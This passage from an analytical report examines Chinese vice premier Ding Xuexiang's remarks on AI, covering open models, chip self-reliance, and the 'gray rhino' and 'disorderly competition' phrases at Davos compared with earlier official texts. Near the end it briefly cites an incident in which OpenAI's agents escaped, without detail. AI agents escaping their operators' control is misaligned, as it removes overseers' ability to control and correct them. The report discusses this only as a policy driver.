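Self-reliance and openness are compatible up to a point. Self-reliance is mostly about what China buys, above all chips, while openness is mostly about what it gives away or sells. A country can refuse to depend on foreign chips and still publish its models. But other countries would come to rely on Chinese technology while China relied on nobody else's. A developing country that followed Ding's Fuzhou advice would be wary of Chinese suppliers as well as American ones.

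China has also taken self-reliance further than the blockades require. By early 2026 the United States was willing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip. Nvidia restarted production in March after Chinese customers placed orders, but the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said none had been sold. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, blamed Nvidia for demanding non-refundable payment in advance. Trivium China blamed Beijing, and argued that keeping the chips out protected Chinese chipmakers but directly hurt the AI companies that needed them.

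If Trivium is right, this particular barrier came from China. The warning about domestic chips that the Wall Street Journal later attributed to Ding is consistent with that account. Trivium reported that Chinese AI companies lacked the chips to serve even their existing customers. If so, China can't have had much computing power to spare for anyone else, including poorer countries.

Critics of China's openness tend to accept that its models are useful but doubt that it shares them out of generosity. Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026) describes Chinese officials at a UN summit in Geneva presenting open models as a development tool for lower-income countries. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a Chinese government think tank, said there that open source was "good for all countries and all groups and all people". Semafor saw the pitch as an attempt by China to shape how the world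 governs AI and to become the developing world's preferred partner.

American politicians and companies also object that Chinese developers copied American models through "distillation", or training one model on the output of another. Ng and Chan reported that Beijing calls the charge groundless. If the charge is true, some of the models China gives away are based partly on American work.

Chinese sources concede much of the critics' case. Cheng and Yang, writing in the state-run China Daily, described China's emphasis on openness as partly an attempt to shape global norms. Yang Zhilin, the founder of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, told them that sharing models could speed up innovation everywhere while giving China "an edge over the closed tech ecosystems of other countries". Xinhua reported that several participants at Wuzhen in November said models had become easier to obtain, so companies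 were now competing over computing power, development tools, industry-specific products, and services. A company can give away its model and make money by selling what customers need to use it.

It isn't clear that openness has made China much money. In one week of March 2026, the Chinese models among the ten most popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, processed 7.4 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while the American ones processed 3.5 trillion. But OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or a similar product directly, so they overstate China's share of the whole market, perhaps by a lot. A month later, Trivium estimated that Chinese AI companies earned roughly a hundredth as much as their American rivals. Openness has apparently done more to win China users than revenue, which suggests that influence explains the policy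 at least as well as profit does.

Countries that receive the offer can still benefit from it. Ng and Chan noted that Chinese open models appeal to developing countries and often cost less than American ones, and a government that downloads one can keep using it whatever China's motives were. But a country without data centres has to rent computing power or get help to build its own centres. For such countries, the infrastructure that Ding talked about at Davos may matter more than the models, but it could also keep them dependent on a Chinese supplier for longer.

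## Does his language on risk go beyond earlier official wording?

Ding went beyond earlier official wording in one respect when he told Davos in January 2025 that competition between countries was a source of danger from AI, which was unusual for a Chinese leader. But he said less about what AI itself might do than China had already put in writing.

### What China had said by the end of 2024

In the 2023 Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that AI brings "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". It called for testing based on risk levels and for "tiered" management, which presumably means stricter rules for more dangerous systems. It wanted countries to stop terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Misuse and loss of control, two of the main worries of AI safety researchers,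 were already part of China's official position in 2023.

Individual officials used more vivid language. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that the world must not let AI become a runaway horse. Li Qiang told Davos in January 2024 that people must control machines, not the other way round, and that AI development needed a red line that nobody should cross. Between those two speeches, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", though the British hosts led the drafting.

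AI safety became a formal task for the Chinese state in July 2024, when the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee that sets policy for years ahead, decided that China would create a system for overseeing it. Concordia AI noted that the decision linked AI safety to national security. That month, the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Li spoke, issued a declaration repeating the call for AI to be safe, reliable, controllable and fair. In September, TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published a framework with provisions on preventing loss of human control.

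Rivalry between countries gets much less attention in these texts. The Initiative asks "major countries" to be prudent with military AI, and in a 2021 position paper China urged them not to seek absolute military advantage from it. Neither warns of a general race to build AI.

### What Ding said at Davos

Ding's best-known line compared AI to a car on an expressway. In the version from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, a driver who isn't sure the brake works "would not feel safe to step on the gas pedal". This restates an old policy in livelier language, since the Initiative already gave "equal emphasis" to development and security.

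In Ding's comparison, the driver wants working brakes in order to go fast, so he wasn't calling for AI development to slow down. Concordia AI took him to mean that safety and development don't conflict. Beijing has kept to that view. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that in September 2026 Beijing dismissed American calls to slow AI development while warning that AI threatened China's own stability.

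Translators render Ding's promise as avoiding "excessive", "reckless" or "unrestrained" competition, and all three wordings leave China free to compete. "Excessive" is probably the safest to quote, because Cao (2025) also used it in *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*, an article for the state-run China Daily. But Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier urges tech innovations for global benefit* (2025) leaves out both the promise and the car analogy. The state news agency would probably have kept the promise if it had been an important new commitment.

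The gray rhino came next, and the translations differ over what the animal stands for.

| Version | The competition | What comes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai | "a disorderly competition" | "it would turn into a 'gray rhino' right in front of us" |
| Xinhua | "disorderly competition among nations" | It "could lead to a 'gray rhino' scenario" |
| Cao | Competition "without order or regulation" | "it could lead to a 'grey rhino' scenario" |
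| Geopolitechs | "uncontrolled competition among nations" | "the 'gray rhino' risks will become imminent" |

Concordia AI read the gray rhino as the race itself. The consulate's sentence allows that reading, though its "it" could also refer to the problem of governing AI, which Ding had just mentioned. In the other three versions, the race brings on the gray rhino, which must therefore be some other harm. The Geopolitechs version separates the two most, describing risks that already exist and that competition brings closer.

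The second reading seems more likely because so many of the translations support it. It makes the warning a little less novel, since Ding would be talking about AI's dangers and blaming competition for worsening them. Under either reading, he didn't describe the harm.

Ding ended with a choice between "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and "Pandora's box", and he didn't specify the dangers there either. Cao's article includes the phrase "uncontrollable risks", but it is outside the quotation marks and seems to be the reporter's explanation.

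### How new was it?

Concordia AI saw Ding's use of "gray rhino" and "disorderly competition" as a sign that the Chinese leadership had become more worried. It considered this the first use of "disorderly competition" to describe AI rivalry between countries.

Both phrases were old, so Concordia AI's claim depends on what Ding applied them to. Michele Wucker, an American writer, introduced the term "gray rhino" at Davos in 2013, and Chinese officials later took it up, mainly to talk about debt. The nearest thing to a precedent for AI is a speech Xi gave to senior officials on 21 January 2019, six years before Ding's answer. Xi told them to guard against gray rhinos and also called for faster work on laws for AI and several other technologies. But he was covering dangers to China of every kind and didn't describe an AI race between countries as one of them, so the speech doesn't contradict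 Concordia AI's claim.

"Disorderly competition" is a stock phrase in Chinese economic policy, usually for companies or local governments that all rush into the same industry. Fortune (2025) reported that Zhang Kailin, an official at China's economic planning agency, promised in August 2025 to avoid "disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach" in AI. Zhang was talking about Chinese provinces and wanted to prevent wasteful investment.

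That is very close to Ding's promise at Davos that China would neither blindly follow others nor compete excessively. Ding supervises economic planning, so he or his speechwriters may have applied the language of industrial policy to relations between countries. If so, he may have been worried partly about waste.

Concordia AI also argued that the phrase "gray rhino" should be taken seriously, because officials seldom apply it to a specific risk and its use in finance has coincided with government action. For example, in late 2020 Guo Shuqing, then China's top banking regulator, called property the country's biggest gray rhino in finance. About a month later, regulators capped the share of their lending that banks could put into property. But regulators had begun to restrict developers' borrowing before Guo spoke, so his phrase reflected a campaign already under way.

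The comparison with finance doesn't fit AI well, because Guo could give orders to Chinese banks while Ding had no power over American AI companies. The most Ding could do about a race between countries was to promise that China would show restraint and ask for common rules, and he did both in the same answer.

Trivium China found less that was new in the speech, as its title *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China's AI positions at Davos* (2025) indicates. It thought Ding's unspoken message was that "China is not the US" on AI policy. Seeing the speech as a restatement is compatible with most of what Concordia AI wrote, since a speaker can restate a policy in stronger words. Trivium's reading fits the car, the treasure cave and the appeal to the UN, but it fits the gray rhino less well because China's earlier texts on AI contain little about a race.

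The timing supports the idea that Ding had Washington in mind. In *Ding warns Davos AI can be ‘Ali Baba’s cave’ or Pandora’s box*, Bela, Chen and colleagues introduced him as the first senior Chinese leader to address global concerns about China's economy and foreign policy since Donald Trump's second term began. Trump had taken office the day before and immediately revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. Anyone at Davos who knew this would have heard a contrast in Ding's talk of brakes and rules. He cannot have been replying to Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project, because Trump announced it later that day.

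Ding didn't name the United States in his answer on AI. He may have been both criticising American policy and worried about a race. China had a practical reason to dislike unregulated competition in any case, because American export controls put it at a disadvantage. That makes it hard to infer from this one answer how much he feared the technology.

### Which dangers does he name?

At Davos, Ding spoke about how countries behave. He said that AI "may also turn into a source of risks", but he didn't mention criminals using it or people losing control of it until 2026.

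| Date | Text or speaker | Misuse | Human control | Race between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Yes | Yes | Only a call for prudence with military AI |
| Jan 2025 | Ding at Davos | No | No | Yes |
| Apr 2026 | Ding at Fuzhou | No | Yes | No |
| July 2026 | Xi in Shanghai | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sept 2026 | Ding in Vladivostok | Yes | Yes | No |

At Fuzhou, according to Xinhua, Ding called for stronger regulation to ensure that AI "always serves and remains under the control of humanity". The Initiative had used almost the same words two and a half years earlier. The main difference is that the Initiative gave the job to "R&D entities", meaning the companies and laboratories that develop AI, whereas Ding gave it to regulators. His focus on regulators follows from the Third Plenum's decision to create an oversight system and suits a speech about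 domestic policy.

Ding went into more detail in Vladivostok in September 2026, again in answer to a question. According to Sputnik, he said it was vital to hold the line on safety, prevent misuse and malicious use, and ensure that AI always stays under human control. His prepared address, as RTHK's *Vice Premier Ding calls for closer China-Russia ties* (2026) summarised it, was about trade and relations with Russia. At Davos, too, he had discussed the dangers of AI only after his address.

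The Chinese wording of this answer shows that Ding's clearest public statement about losing control of AI is a light paraphrase of Xi. In July Xi had listed the same three tasks in the same order, according to Xinhua. Xi's phrase for human control was *renlei kongzhi zhi xia* ("under human control"), and Ding's was *renlei de zhangkong zhi zhong* ("within humanity's grasp"), which means the same thing.

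No record of these speeches shows Ding describing a catastrophe, such as an AI system that escapes its operators or helps someone make a biological weapon. "Human control" is also a loose term. It could mean that a person must approve a machine's decisions or that a regulator can shut a system down. In China it could also cover the state's control over what AI tells people. By October Ding was less specific again. Xinhua's summary of his meeting with the Tsinghua advisory board mentions "common security" but no particular danger.

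### Did other leaders take up his phrases?

China took two policy steps on AI risk in the weeks after Ding spoke at Davos, but they are poor evidence that he changed anything. Concordia AI traced both to the Third Plenum, six months before his speech. On 25 February 2025 the government published a new national emergency plan that listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later Xi led a Politburo study session on public safety, which put AI in the same category as natural disasters and unsafe food.

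When the Politburo studied AI that April, Xi said that it brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. He asked for new laws, and for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. In July 2025 Li Qiang told the World AI Conference that the world urgently needed to agree on how to balance development and security. These were familiar themes, and neither leader is known to have mentioned a gray rhino on either occasion.

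Chinese leaders' language on loss of control became stronger in 2026. A few weeks after Li spoke in Dalian about technology getting out of control, Xi told the Shanghai conference that the faster AI advanced, the sooner countries must improve their safeguards against losing control of it. According to Xinhua, he repeated his list from April 2025 and added misuse and human control. The most likely reason is AI's progress, along with incidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents, which also alarmed other governments.

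Xi wanted AI to be like a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily, and Xinhua's commentators added that keeping AI safe did not mean shackling it. This is the same idea as Ding's car metaphor, but it is too common to credit to Ding, and Zhang Jun had already used a horse metaphor in 2023.

China's security officials have since been more explicit than Ding about what they fear. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay listing six main risks from AI. One, Rao reported, was a threat to the security of China's political regime, which Ding has not raised in his remarks to foreign audiences. Chen also wanted China to quickly set up a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

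Ding's two distinctive phrases don't seem to have caught on. Neither appears in Xinhua's long commentary on Xi's July speech, and Ding didn't use either in the published versions of his remarks in Fuzhou, in Vladivostok or to the Tsinghua board. Officials did use "disorderly competition" again when discussing AI, but in Zhang Kailin's domestic sense.

The idea behind the phrases has had somewhat more success than the phrases themselves. In May 2026 China and the United States agreed to open a dialogue on AI, the closest the two main competitors have come to discussing their race. It is hard to credit Ding with this, because the two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
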